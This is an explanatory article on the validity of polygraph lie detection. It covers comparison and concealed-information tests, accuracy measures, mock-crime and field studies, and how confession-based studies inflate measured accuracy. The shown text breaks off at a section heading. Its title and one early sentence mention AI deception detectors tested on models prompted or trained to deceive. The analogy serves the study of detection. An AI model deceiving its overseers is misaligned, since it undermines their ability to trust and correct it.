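# Laboratory and field validity of lie detection: the polygraph, and AI deception detectors tested on constructed deceivers

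## How a polygraph test works and how its accuracy is measured

In a polygraph test, an examiner asks a person yes-or-no questions while sensors record breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. The examiner then infers from the recordings whether the person lied. Police use the test to investigate particular crimes, and security agencies use it to screen applicants and staff. The US Department of Energy commissioned the best-known review of the research, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). According to that review, practitioners claim that certain bodily reactions are stronger when people lie than when they tell the truth, not that the instrument measures lying directly.

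Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from experiments in which some volunteers commit a staged offence, known as a mock crime, and then deny it. The test catches most of these liars, and its accuracy was clearly above chance in the 52 laboratory datasets that the National Research Council plotted. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well the test works on real suspects, who have far more to lose and may have studied how to beat it. AI developers now face a similar problem, because they test deception detectors on models that they have prompted or trained to deceive.

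### One test, from interview to verdict

Suppose a man suspected of burglary denies it and agrees to a polygraph test. The examiner will probably use the comparison question test (CQT), the most common format worldwide. It opens with a pre-test interview of 30 minutes to two hours or more, in which the examiner explains the procedure, asks about the man's health and goes through the questions with him.

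The interview is also meant to convince the examinee that the instrument will detect a lie. In many versions, the examiner asks the examinee to pick a playing card and then deny, card by card, having picked it, while wearing the sensors. The National Research Council notes that such demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee.

Two kinds of question matter for the result of the test. Relevant questions, such as "Did you break into that house?", concern the crime. Comparison questions, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?", concern other misdeeds. Most people have stolen something, but the examiner conducts the interview so that the suspect will answer "no" and will either be lying or feel unsure. Some examiners prefer a directed lie. They ask, for example, whether the suspect ever told even one lie before the age of 20, and instruct him to answer "no". Advocates of directed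 lies argue that they are easier to standardise than the usual comparison questions, which depend on what the examiner learns in each interview.

The examiner pauses after every answer so that the person's body can settle, and repeats the series of questions several times. The examiner then compares the person's reactions with each other, because people vary too much for any absolute level of sweating or blood pressure to show whether someone is lying. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, describe the predicted pattern as a crossover, in which liars react more to the relevant questions and truthful people react more to the comparison questions.

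To score the recordings, many examiners rate each bodily measure at each relevant question from +3 to –3. By convention, a negative number means the relevant question drew the larger reaction. Examiners then add up the ratings and compare the total with two cutoffs. A total below the lower cutoff counts as deceptive, a total above the upper cutoff as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. The National Research Council points out that the cutoffs are policy choices, and it found little awareness of this among the agencies that use the test.

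The usual explanation for the crossover is fear. A burglar who lies about the burglary risks prison, while a lie about an old petty theft carries little risk, so the relevant question should alarm him more. Other accounts attribute the crossover to a conflict between the habit of honesty and the need to lie, or to an emotional reaction that the crime conditioned in the offender. The National Research Council objects that, under some conditions, all of these theories predict that truthful people will react just as liars do. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, and a truthful man may react strongly to an accusation because someone once falsely accused him or because he senses that the examiner thinks him guilty.

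The test is weakest with truthful suspects, because it clears them only if a vague question about past dishonesty troubles them more than a direct question about a crime for which they may go to prison. The National Research Council found no mock-crime study with independent evidence that the two kinds of question affect liars and truthful people as the method requires.

### Testing for recognition

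The psychologist David Lykken proposed the guilty knowledge test in 1959 to get round this problem. Most researchers now call it the concealed information test (CIT). The examiner asks about details that only the investigators and someone who was there would know, rather than whether the suspect committed the crime. Each question comes with several possible answers. In an example the National Research Council takes from Japanese practice, the examiner asks whether a burglar got in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. The suspect denies knowledge of each. If he reacts most strongly to the true answer on this and several other details, the examiner concludes that he is hiding knowledge of the crime.

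The CIT is based on the theory that when something new or personally significant catches the attention of a person or animal, it triggers a brief involuntary reaction called the orienting response. A guest at a noisy party, for example, turns on hearing his own name. The bathroom window is significant to the burglar, but an innocent man has no reason to react to it more than to the other four answers. Even if he is frightened, his fear should affect all five alike.

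In theory, this design also gives a known error rate for innocent people. An innocent suspect has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true answer on one question, so the chance of doing so on all five questions is (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. The calculation assumes that nothing else makes the true answer stand out. The National Research Council gives the example of a murder committed with a nickel-plated revolver, where a suspect who knows nothing about the crime but owns an unregistered pistol of another kind may react to questions about handguns in general. The test can also miss guilty suspects, because orienting responses fade with repetition and because they may never have noticed the detail in question.

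The larger obstacle to using the CIT is that investigators need several details that have not reached the press or the suspect, and a screening interview about unspecified espionage has none. Honts and colleagues report that Japan, the one country where police use the CIT widely, runs about 5,000 such tests a year, equal to 0.6 percent of the criminal acts investigated there in 2018. Most of the dispute about real suspects therefore concerns the CQT.

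### Four numbers and a table

Sensitivity is the share of liars whom the test calls deceptive. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom the test calls deceptive. Some studies instead report specificity, which is 100 percent minus the false positive rate. The base rate is the share of liars among the people tested, and it depends on whom the police or the employer choose to examine. The accuracy index, written A or AUC, is easier to define after an example.

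Take 100 suspects, half of them lying, and an examiner who must call every one of them either deceptive or truthful. These figures scale down a hypothetical case from the National Research Council:

| Test result | Liars | Truthful people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Truthful | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The test detects 40 of the 50 people who lie, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and wrongly fails 8 of the 50 who tell the truth, a false positive rate of 16 percent. The examiner correctly classifies 82 of the 100 people, but 8 of the 48 who fail, or one in six, are truthful. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by members of the team behind the 2003 review, discusses the same proportions and argues that a failed test of this quality would leave reasonable doubt about guilt.

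If only 10 of the 100 people are liars, the same test catches 8 of them and wrongly fails about 14 of the 90 truthful people, so nearly two thirds of those who fail are truthful. The percentage of correct calls hardly changes, at about 84.

The cutoff matters as much as the base rate. An examiner who wants to protect the innocent can require a more extreme score before calling anyone deceptive. In the National Research Council's example, a cutoff that catches only half of the liars lowers the false positive rate from 16 to about 3 percent, and one that catches a fifth of them lowers it to less than half of one percent. With equal numbers of liars and truthful people, the percentage of correct calls falls from 82 to 73 and then to 60. These changes come from the cutoff alone, because the charts and the overlap between the two groups' scores are the same in all three cases.

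The accuracy index (A) measures that overlap independently of the cutoff. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. This area equals the chance that a randomly picked liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly picked truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the example, A is 0.90 whichever cutoff the examiner adopts and however many of the suspects are lying.

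An accuracy index of 0.90 means that an examiner shown one liar and one truth-teller would correctly tell them apart 90 percent of the time. In practice, examiners judge suspects one at a time, and the percentage of correct judgments is lower. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped distributions and the cutoff makes the two kinds of error equally likely, an index of 0.90 corresponds to 81.8 percent correct, 0.80 to 72.5 percent, and 0.70 to 66 percent.

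In practice, examiners do not share a cutoff. The National Research Council describes a 1981 mock-crime study in which six experienced interpreters rated the charts of 30 people, half of them guilty, on an eight-step scale of confidence. If all six had used the same step as the cutoff, the most cautious interpreter would have failed 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

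Reported accuracy also depends on how a study counts inconclusive results. In the table's example, forced calls on all 100 charts were right 82 times. Suppose the examiner instead labels the 20 charts closest to the cutoff inconclusive, ten from each group, and that forced calls on those 20 would have been right 11 times. Of the remaining 80 calls, 71 are right. Accuracy is then 89 percent if the study leaves out the inconclusive tests, but 71 percent if it counts them as failures. This choice matters in practice because the share of inconclusive results ranged from 0 to 50 percent in nine datasets from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school.

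The National Research Council's 2003 review treated "inconclusive" as a middle grade of suspicion, which yields two points on the curve for A instead of one. Honts and colleagues instead use a correlation. They code guilty people as –1 and innocent people as 1, code deceptive, inconclusive and truthful results as –1, 0 and 1, and correlate the two sets of numbers. An inconclusive result therefore lowers the correlation, but by less than an error does. The 100 suspects with 20 inconclusive charts give about 0.69 on this measure, the same as the average that Honts and colleagues found across 138 datasets. This figure is a correlation, not a percentage of correct results, and it is not comparable with a value of A. Honts and colleagues also write that the 2003 review ignored inconclusive outcomes, which does not match the review's own account of its method.

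### From the volunteer to the suspect

A study can have two kinds of problems that don't show up in any of these numbers. The first is poor internal validity, which means that the study doesn't support its conclusion about the people who took part in it. To have internal validity, the researchers must know who lied, and the lying must be what made the groups react differently. Mock-crime studies do well here. The experimenter randomly chooses who commits the theft, so the ground truth (independent knowledge of who lied) is not in doubt.

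External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. Randomly assigning volunteers does not ensure it. The National Research Council argues that if the polygraph performs well in a mock-crime experiment, one can conclude only that it works for people like those volunteers in situations like that one. The reactions might differ if the crime were real, if someone had coached the liars, or if the examinees resembled actual burglars. Another examiner might also have worded the questions slightly differently and got a different result.

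Further experiments can settle some of these points but never all of them, so the National Research Council asks for a tested explanation of how the test works as well as a record of hits and misses. It makes a comparison with airport X-ray machines, where engineers understand how different materials appear in an image and so can have some confidence that a machine will detect a kind of concealed object that no trial has included. The fear theory of the CQT gives much less basis for such confidence. It implies that guilty suspects will react more strongly to the relevant questions when they face a real prospect of prison, which would make the test more accurate in the police station than in the laboratory. But that prospect may also strengthen the reactions of innocent suspects, and the theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

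The main defenders of the CQT are the psychologists David Raskin, John Kircher and Charles Honts, and the American Polygraph Association, a professional body with more than 2,800 members. Its main critics are Lykken, William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Raskin developed a leading version of the CQT and Lykken invented its rival.

Proponents of the polygraph test claim that it is at least 90 percent accurate, according to Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). Iacono and Ben-Shakhar respond that the test does better than chance but that its error rate is unknown. Honts and colleagues consider the critics' dismissal of laboratory work speculative and propose to check it by comparing studies that differ in setting, examinees and motivation. If accuracy is similar across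 these studies, they argue, the laboratory experiments should be taken seriously as evidence about real suspects.

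## Mock-crime experiments and what they found

Most mock-crime experiments follow a similar plan. *The Finapres (Volume Clamp) Recording Method in Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Examinations* (Podlesny and Kircher, 1999) describes a typical one. The inflatable arm cuff that records blood pressure during a polygraph test often hurts, and researchers at the FBI and the University of Utah wanted to know whether a small finger cuff called the Finapres could replace it. To compare the two cuffs, they needed some people who were certainly lying and others who were certainly telling the truth.

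### Ten dollars from a purse

A temporary employment firm recruited the volunteers, who were paid and could earn another $100 by passing the polygraph test. Of the 149 people who turned up, 120 remained in the final data, half men and half women, aged 18 to 43. An assistant used a randomised list to assign each volunteer to be guilty or innocent and to wear the finger cuff, the arm cuff or both, which made six groups of 20.

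The volunteers got their instructions from a tape. Those in the guilty role walked to a second lounge, found a purse, took two $5 bills from it and hid them in their clothes. The tape told them to leave no fingerprints, to prepare an alibi, and to keep and spend the money. Those in the innocent role heard that someone had stolen money and that they were suspects, and stayed where they were. An FBI agent then questioned each volunteer about the theft. Everyone denied it, signed a statement saying so and agreed to take a polygraph test.

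Podlesny gave all the tests himself, between three days and two weeks later, and learned who had played which role only after he had finished the last one. Before starting the CQT, he had each volunteer agree that they were not the kind of person who would lie or steal, which made an old theft awkward to admit. The relevant questions were three versions of "Did you take that money from the purse?" The comparison questions asked about earlier thefts, for example whether the volunteer had ever stolen anything before 1994. If someone admitted to one, Podlesny feigned surprise and reworded the question to exclude it, until the person could answer "no". He went through the list of ten questions four times, with five minutes of rest between rounds.

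A computer program then measured the reactions and classified each volunteer, and four instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph school scored the charts separately without knowing who was guilty. With the finger cuff, the program correctly classified about 88 percent of the guilty volunteers and 84 percent of the innocent ones. Those percentages leave out inconclusive results, which made up 20 percent of the guilty group and 5 percent of the innocent group. In groups of 20, this means the program classified 14 guilty volunteers correctly and two incorrectly, with four inconclusive results. It classified 16 innocent volunteers correctly and three incorrectly, with one inconclusive result. Overall, it was correct for 30 of the 40 people, or 75 percent, and for about 86 percent of those it classified. The finger cuff did at least as well as the arm cuff.

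The researchers had watched the thefts on a television monitor, so they knew for certain who was lying. Because the roles came from a random list, the guilty and innocent groups should have differed only by chance in age, nervousness or habitual honesty. The researchers did not need a confession or conviction to establish guilt or innocence, so a test's result could not affect whether they counted the case. Podlesny also had no case file that might have made him suspect one volunteer more than another.

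The experiment cannot separate reactions to lying from reactions to the memory of the theft, because the guilty volunteers had both stolen money and lied about it, while the innocent ones had done neither. A fifth of the volunteers are also missing from the results, and random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the people who drop out resemble those who stay.

### Fifty-two datasets

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy for its 2003 review. Only 57 met minimal scientific standards and gave usable figures, and most of those were laboratory experiments. The laboratory experiments supplied 52 datasets covering 3,099 polygraph tests. The median dataset included 48 people, and only five included 100 or more.

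The median accuracy index across the 52 datasets is 0.86, and the middle half lie between 0.81 and 0.91. If scores are bell-shaped and error rates are equal, 0.86 corresponds to about 78 percent correct. The National Research Council reported the median and the middle half because it distrusted the extreme results, some of which came from small samples or biased designs. It declined to calculate a pooled estimate because the experiments differed too much for anyone to say what population or test conditions it would describe.

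The CIT has a sounder theoretical basis than the CQT, but it did only slightly better in these experiments. The National Research Council found a median index of 0.88 in 13 CIT datasets and 0.85 in 37 CQT datasets. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank when the reviewers compared averages instead of medians. The 13 datasets exclude CIT experiments in which every participant had something to conceal, since those cannot be used to measure how often the test wrongly implicates someone who knows nothing.

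Results varied greatly between experiments. When the cutoff was strict enough to fail only about 10 percent of truthful people, the test caught anywhere from 43 to 100 percent of the liars. At a looser cutoff, which failed 30 percent of truthful people, it caught 64 to 100 percent. Small samples explain part of this variation. If a test really catches 80 percent of liars, an experiment with 24 liars will usually catch between 15 and 23 of them, or 63 to 96 percent. But the National Research Council found that many of the results were too far apart for sampling error to explain. It found no connection between accuracy and sample size, scientific quality, source of funding or closeness to real testing. The test was no more accurate in later experiments than in earlier ones.

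Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin (1989) had more success explaining the spread in *Meta-Analysis of Mock Crime Studies of the Control Question Polygraph Technique*, which covered a smaller set of 14 CQT experiments. They attributed only 24 percent of the variation to sampling error. The test did better when the volunteers were not students, when both the guilty and the innocent could win money by passing, and when the scorers followed normal field practice. In the least realistic experiment, which had none of these features, the volunteers were psychology students who were told only that intelligent and well-adjusted people can pass the test. The scorers had to reach a verdict from one chart, although field examiners normally use at least three. They caught 71 percent of the guilty students and cleared 49 percent of the innocent ones.

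Kircher and colleagues conclude that experiments should imitate field conditions closely, and they estimate that the three features together may account for as much as 65 percent of the variation. Separately, the correlations they report would account for 37, 53 and 45 percent, which total far more than 65, so the features must overlap. Fourteen experiments are too few to show which of them matters. Kircher and Raskin had also run several of the experiments, including one that cleared 97 percent of its innocent volunteers. The National Research Council's larger dataset lends little support to their conclusion, because experiments that its reviewers rated as closer to real testing were no more accurate.

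The choice of mock crime may also contribute to the variation. In the 1990s the Defense Department's polygraph school tried out a series of staged thefts to see which would work as laboratory crimes. In *Test of a mock theft scenario*, for example, Ingram (1996) tested 20 soldier trainees on the theft of a valuable coin. When a scenario in a study by Senter and Dollins failed to give the "desired level of accuracy", the school's director called for better ways of manipulating the participants. The director may have been right, because a theft that leaves volunteers unmoved is a poor imitation of a crime. But researchers who drop the scenarios in which the test does badly will end up with a laboratory crime that suits the test. The National Research Council included six reports from this series in the studies it pooled.

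### Prison inmates and psychopaths

Some researchers have tried to make laboratory studies more realistic by testing people who had committed real crimes. They were especially interested in psychopathy, a lasting pattern of manipulation, impulsiveness and lack of empathy. Psychopaths have a reputation for being good at deceiving people, and earlier research had found that their bodies react weakly to stress. If their bodies also react weakly when they lie, a polygraph test might miss the offenders police most want to catch.

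Raskin (1975), in *Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population*, tested 48 men in a British Columbia prison. A researcher had diagnosed half of them as psychopaths from their prison files. Raskin published the study with the psychologist Robert Hare in 1978. An assistant flipped a coin to decide whether each man would play a guilty or innocent role. The guilty men had to slip into a room that was normally off-limits, take a $20 bill from an envelope in a drawer, hide it in a pocket and deny having it. Every man who passed the test, guilty or innocent, got $20, nearly a month's wages at the 75 cents a day that prison jobs paid.

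The examiner did not know who was guilty or who was a psychopath. He gave each man a CQT, collected three to seven charts depending on how clear the results were, and scored them himself. He correctly identified 21 of the 24 guilty men and 21 of the 24 innocent men. He wrongly failed two innocent men, cleared no guilty men, and found four tests inconclusive. The psychopaths were no harder to detect than the others. He classified 23 of the 24 psychopaths correctly and one wrongly, and their reactions were at least as strong as those of the other inmates.

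Lykken, who invented the CIT, objected that the prisoners faced no realistic threat and that the man who scored the charts had also interviewed them. An examiner who has spent an hour with a prisoner may pick up something from his manner, even without knowing the prisoner's role. Christopher Patrick designed a second prison experiment to meet both objections and published it with William Iacono in 1989. *The validity of lie detection with criminal psychopaths*, Patrick's 1987 thesis, reports that he too tested 24 psychopaths and 24 other inmates about a mock theft. But he made a consequence for the whole group depend on its members' results, used experienced professional examiners, and had the charts scored by people who had not met the men.

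The test again caught psychopaths as easily as the other inmates. Leaving out inconclusive results, it correctly classified 87 percent of the guilty men but only 56 percent of the innocent ones, compared with 91 percent of the innocent men in Raskin's experiment. This gap is probably too large to be chance, even with only 24 innocent men in each experiment. Patrick had changed the threat, the examiners and the scoring together, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the gap. The stronger threat may have frightened innocent men into reacting like guilty ones, or Raskin's examiner may have cleared some innocent men partly because of how they behaved in the interview.

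A third experiment, by D. L. Hammond in 1980, also found psychopaths no harder to detect than alcoholics or people with neither condition. The National Research Council still considered it premature to conclude that personality makes little difference, because there were few good studies and most were too small to detect a moderate effect. The Council left the psychopaths out of its pooled figures, so the 52 datasets include only the other inmates from these prison experiments.

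There is less evidence on other differences between examinees. In two experiments from 1980, innocent people whose sweat glands were often active for no apparent reason were more likely to fail a CIT, but a later study of the CQT found no such link. The polygraph school's training records show significantly more false positives among 81 truthful Black examinees than among 320 truthful white ones. A later set of 375 tests at the school showed no reliable difference in accuracy, and the National Research Council could not find a research report on the earlier tests. It is therefore unclear whether the test is equally accurate for both groups.

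### What the laboratory leaves out

Mock-crime researchers gain control by removing much of what surrounds a real accusation. Even the prisoners lied because someone had told them to. If people react to lying because they feel guilty, an authorised lie should produce weaker reactions, and laboratory figures would be too low. But real offenders have chosen to commit a crime, and some may lie more calmly than an average volunteer, which would make the laboratory figures too high. An experimenter could let people choose whether to cheat, but would then lose random assignment and might have few liars to test. In an Israeli study of policemen who had an opportunity to cheat on an aptitude test, only two of the 15 men who took the polygraph test had cheated.

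The staged offence is also unusually clear and recent. Podlesny's volunteers knew whether they had taken $10 from a purse, and they were tested within two weeks. Police may question a suspect about something that happened years ago, when his memory of the details and his feelings about it may have faded. They may also question him about an act he doesn't regard as a crime, such as taking money he believes the victim owed him. The National Research Council expects such differences to make the test look better in the laboratory than it is in the field.

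Most volunteers also know little about polygraph tests, and the pooled figures exclude anyone the researchers taught to beat one. Measured accuracy should therefore be higher than in a population where some suspects have prepared. The volunteers' trust in the polygraph may raise it too. Kircher, Packard and colleagues (2001) describe an experiment in which 192 students, half of them guilty of a mock theft, first took three card tests and were told that the polygraph had caught them on none, one, two or all three. The more often the students believed it had caught them, the better their skin reactions in the main test separated the guilty from the innocent, but their heart rates and pupils showed no such effect. A suspect who has read that the card test can be a trick may be harder to convince that the polygraph works.

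The effect of the choice of volunteers is less clear. Most are students, military trainees or people recruited through employment agencies, and the National Research Council saw no specific reason to think they were unusually easy or hard to test.

Examiners in research tend to be better trained than those in the field, with well-maintained equipment and a fixed procedure. This should also make the laboratory figures too high. But field examiners, unlike laboratory examiners, usually know the evidence against the suspect. An examiner who has read a convincing case file may reach the right verdict whatever the charts show. Field results would then look better than laboratory results even if the polygraph itself were no more accurate.

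Mock-crime experiments most obviously lack serious consequences for failing the test. Podlesny's volunteers stood to lose a $100 bonus, while a suspect may lose his job or go to prison. Fear may strengthen the reactions of both liars and truthful people, so the low stakes could distort the accuracy figures in either direction. The National Research Council points out that if lying in an experiment carried serious risks, the people assigned to lie would be more likely to drop out. It thought the difficulties of assigning people at random to lie under such stakes "may be insurmountable".

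A new medical test usually does better in its first trials than in everyday use, because early trials compare people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly well, and experts handle the samples. The National Research Council saw the same pattern in polygraph research and concluded that the 0.81 to 0.91 range most likely overstates the accuracy of polygraph tests in real criminal investigations. This is an argument by analogy, and it does not show how large the overstatement is. But several of the differences between the laboratory and the field are likely to lower accuracy in the field, and none would clearly raise it.

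Gougler, Nelson and colleagues draw a milder conclusion in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 review for the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body. They accept that laboratory studies may not represent everything that influences a field test, but they gave laboratory and field studies equal weight, partly because the National Research Council had found little difference in accuracy between the two. The Council believed both accuracy figures were too high, however, so their similarity doesn't show that either is right.

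Some older figures suggest that mock crimes make the polygraph look less accurate than it is. A 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that polygraph tests correctly identified 61 percent of people in laboratory experiments and 82 percent of suspects in field studies. Kircher and colleagues used this report as the starting point for their analysis of 14 experiments. But the field researchers did not know who was lying as surely as an experimenter does, so the comparison is not strong evidence for the polygraph.

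## Field studies and the problem of using confessions as proof

Field researchers study people who took polygraph tests in real investigations, so they have to find out afterwards who was lying. They take charts from the files of police forces or examiners and look for cases that later evidence resolved. Other examiners then score those charts blind, without knowing the facts of the case or the original verdict.

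A few researchers tried to establish who was guilty by having a panel of experts judge each case from its file, with the polygraph results removed. But a panel can be wrong, especially when the file is thin, and court verdicts are even less reliable for this purpose. Most field researchers therefore use the confession criterion, counting a suspect as guilty if he confessed and as innocent if someone else confessed to the crime.

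### Charts from the Secret Service

In the 1980s, David Raskin, John Kircher, Charles Honts and Steven Horowitz carried out one of the more careful field studies. They reported the results to the National Institute of Justice in 1988, and the American Polygraph Association published the report in *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* in 2019. The charts came from the US Secret Service, which gave more than 1,000 polygraph tests a year in criminal cases. The Office of Technology Assessment had reported that admissions and confessions confirmed more than 90 percent of the agency's results. The researchers hoped this high rate would keep them from relying on a small, unrepresentative set of cases.

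The researchers searched the records of 1,757 tests from two years and found 241, or 14 percent, in which an admission or confession followed the test. They also required physical evidence to back up each confession, such as the printing plates a counterfeiter had described or the money stolen from a bank, which ruled out many more cases. They had planned on 160 confirmed examinees, half of them truthful. After two further searches they had 119, of whom 66 had lied, 39 had told the truth, and 14 had lied on one relevant question and told the truth on another. They could not confirm the innocence of anyone who had been the only suspect in a case.

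Six Secret Service examiners and a psychophysiologist then scored a random selection of the charts blind. The main results cover 63 people whose confirmed answers were either all lies or all true. Judging one question at a time, the six examiners called 65 percent of the lies deceptive, 4 percent truthful and 31 percent inconclusive. They called 52 percent of the true answers truthful, 9 percent deceptive and 39 percent inconclusive. Excluding inconclusive results, they were right about 94 percent of the lies and 85 percent of the true answers. They did worse with 13 people who had mixed lies and truth in the same test, where only 63 percent of their decisions about true answers were correct.

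The examiners who had given the original tests did better. They were right in 95 percent of their decisions on lies and 96 percent of their decisions on true answers, and they had fewer inconclusive results. They had also met the suspects and knew the evidence, and Raskin and colleagues concluded that they had probably used this knowledge when they scored the charts. This is why field researchers prefer blind scores. But blind scoring can't remove all of the examiner's influence. The National Research Council points out that an examiner who expects a suspect to be guilty may question him differently and so change the reactions recorded on the chart.

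### Seven datasets

Only seven field studies met the minimum standards of the National Research Council's 2003 review. They covered 582 polygraph tests, between 25 and 122 per study. The accuracy index ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. This median is slightly higher than the laboratory median of 0.86, but statistically indistinguishable from it.

Results from earlier field studies varied just as widely. According to Raskin and colleagues, blind scorers were right 64 percent of the time in a 1977 study by Frank Horvath and 98 percent of the time in a 1976 study by Raskin. They attribute Horvath's low figure partly to his choice of examinees, who included victims and witnesses as well as suspects. A later reanalysis found that all but one of the truthful people who wrongly failed in Horvath's study were victims or witnesses. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating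 accuracy for suspects, but it does show that a number of people with no crime to hide reacted as liars are supposed to.

All seven studies in the pool looked back at old cases. The National Research Council could not find any field study that had been planned before the tests took place, with data collected for that purpose. Most of the studies also did not report whether the suspect confessed during the polygraph session or as a direct result of failing the test. This matters because an examiner who tells a suspect that he has failed, and then presses him to confess, helps to produce the evidence later used to confirm the test result.

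### How confessions inflate accuracy

Let *s* be the true sensitivity of the test. Let *f* be the share of guilty suspects who confess after failing, and *p* the share who confess after passing. Among all guilty suspects, the proportion who fail and then confess is *sf*, and the proportion who pass and then confess is (1 − *s*)*p*. A study that relies on confessions includes only these two groups, so it finds:

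measured sensitivity = *sf* / (*sf* + (1 − *s*)*p*)

The National Research Council gives an example of 300 guilty suspects who take a test that catches two thirds of liars. Of the 200 who fail, 30 percent confess, which gives 60 confessions. Of the 100 who pass, 10 percent confess, which gives 10. A researcher who studies only the cases confirmed by confession finds 70 guilty suspects, 60 of whom failed the test, and reports a sensitivity of 86 percent, although the true figure is 67 percent. The study leaves out the 230 guilty suspects who never confessed, 90 of whom passed the test.

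The size of the bias depends only on the ratio of *f* to *p*. If failing the test makes a guilty suspect three times as likely to confess, the odds that a confirmed liar failed are three times the true odds. In the example, the true odds are 2 to 1 and the measured odds are 6 to 1. The table applies the formula to three levels of true sensitivity.

| True sensitivity | Failing makes no difference to confessions | Confession 3 times as likely after failing | Confession 10 times as likely after failing | Nobody confesses after passing |
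|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 50% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 67% | 67% | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

In the last column *p* is zero, so the formula reduces to *sf*/*sf*, which equals 1 whatever the value of *s*. An examiner who tossed a coin would then appear to catch every liar, because the liars he missed would not confess and so would be left out of the study. This extreme is plausible because examiners often interrogate suspects who fail, while a suspect who passes gives the police a reason to look elsewhere.

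Scoring the charts blind does not solve this problem. If *p* is zero, the original examiner had already judged every guilty suspect's chart in the study deceptive. A second examiner with similar training will usually agree with the first, whether or not the first was right for good reasons. The six blind scorers in the Secret Service study agreed closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 between their scores. Blind scores from confession cases may therefore show mainly that examiners read charts alike.

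Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans look suspicious, they seldom discover the cancers that the scan missed, so the scan appears more sensitive than it is. Medical researchers can correct for this by ordering biopsies for a sample of patients with clear scans, but polygraph researchers have no equivalent procedure for a suspect who passes and does not confess.

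### Eight hundred crimes and a coin

The formula covers only guilty suspects. In 1991 William Iacono published a thought experiment in which confessions distort the results for innocent suspects as well. Police investigate 800 crimes with a polygraph test that works no better than a coin flip. Each crime has two suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and the guilty one takes the test first in half of the cases. If the first suspect fails, the police do not test the second. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20 percent confess when interrogated, and nobody else confesses.

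In the 400 cases where the police test the guilty suspect first, 200 fail and 40 of those confess. The other 200 pass, and no confession resolves their cases. In the 400 cases where the police test the innocent suspect first, 200 fail, and the police never test the real culprit. The other 200 innocent suspects pass, so the police test the guilty suspects next. Of these, 100 fail and 20 confess. Those 20 confessions also clear the 20 innocent suspects who passed in the same cases.

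The police gave 1,200 tests, and half of the coin's results were wrong. But a researcher who later searches the files for confessions will find 60 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and 20 innocent suspects, all of whom passed. In that sample, the coin appears to have been right 80 times out of 80.

Honts and Steven Thurber published a reply in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They argue that Iacono chose his assumptions to produce the conclusion he wanted. They write that few real cases have exactly two suspects and that, in their experience, the police commonly test all of them. Guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, when new evidence turns up or as part of a plea bargain. Innocent people sometimes confess falsely after an examiner tells them they have failed. Police also have evidence other than the polygraph. Honts and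 Thurber consider the 20 percent confession rate arbitrary, because the Defense Department reported in 2002 that more than 90 percent of failed tests in one of its programmes led to relevant admissions.

The confession rate does not change the result. If 90 percent of the guilty suspects who failed had confessed, the researcher would have found 270 guilty and 90 innocent suspects instead of 60 and 20, and the coin would still have appeared right every time. The objection about testing everyone is stronger. If the police test both suspects in all 800 cases, 400 guilty suspects fail and 80 of them confess. Those confessions clear 80 innocent suspects, half of whom failed the test, so the study correctly finds that the coin is useless with innocent people. But all 80 guilty suspects in the study failed, so the coin still appears to catch every liar.

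If some guilty people confess after passing, the bias shrinks but does not disappear. Suppose that 5 percent of them do, compared with 20 percent of those who fail. A coin toss used as the test would then have a measured sensitivity of 80 percent, rather than the 100 percent it would have if only those who failed confessed. Its true sensitivity is still 50 percent. False confessions also inflate measured accuracy, because an innocent person who fails the test and then falsely confesses is recorded as a correctly detected liar. The Secret Service study had some protection against this because it required physical evidence.

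Honts and Thurber also test what they call the Iacono hypothesis, the broader claim that the CQT is no better than chance and that confession studies greatly exaggerate its accuracy. They know of no study in which the CQT performed at chance level, and they consider this strong evidence against the hypothesis. But Iacono and Ben-Shakhar accept that the test does better than chance. The thought experiment uses a coin to show how little a high score in a confession study proves, and it doesn't assume that the polygraph performs at chance level.

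In the more serious part of their reply, Honts and Thurber argue that if confessions greatly inflated field results, field studies would report much higher accuracy than laboratory studies, and they do not. The later meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues also found no reliable difference. This argument assumes that the test is equally accurate on volunteers and real suspects, which is the point in dispute. If the test actually caught 67 percent of guilty suspects and confessions raised the measured figure to 86 percent, the field results would look much like those from a laboratory where it caught 86 percent.

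Honts and Thurber also use a 2013 review of 215 exonerations in which polygraph tests had played some part. In 23 of these cases the innocent person had failed a polygraph test before trial, and in 44 the person had passed one. Chance would have produced about equal numbers, so the figures count against chance accuracy, but 23 failures out of 67 tests is a false positive rate of 34 percent, far above the 10 percent or less that proponents claim. Neither side can rely much on this rate. Suspects who failed may have been more likely to be convicted, which would put too many failures in the sample, while a lawyer trying to free a client is more likely to publicise a test the client passed.

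### Looking for evidence that the test did not produce

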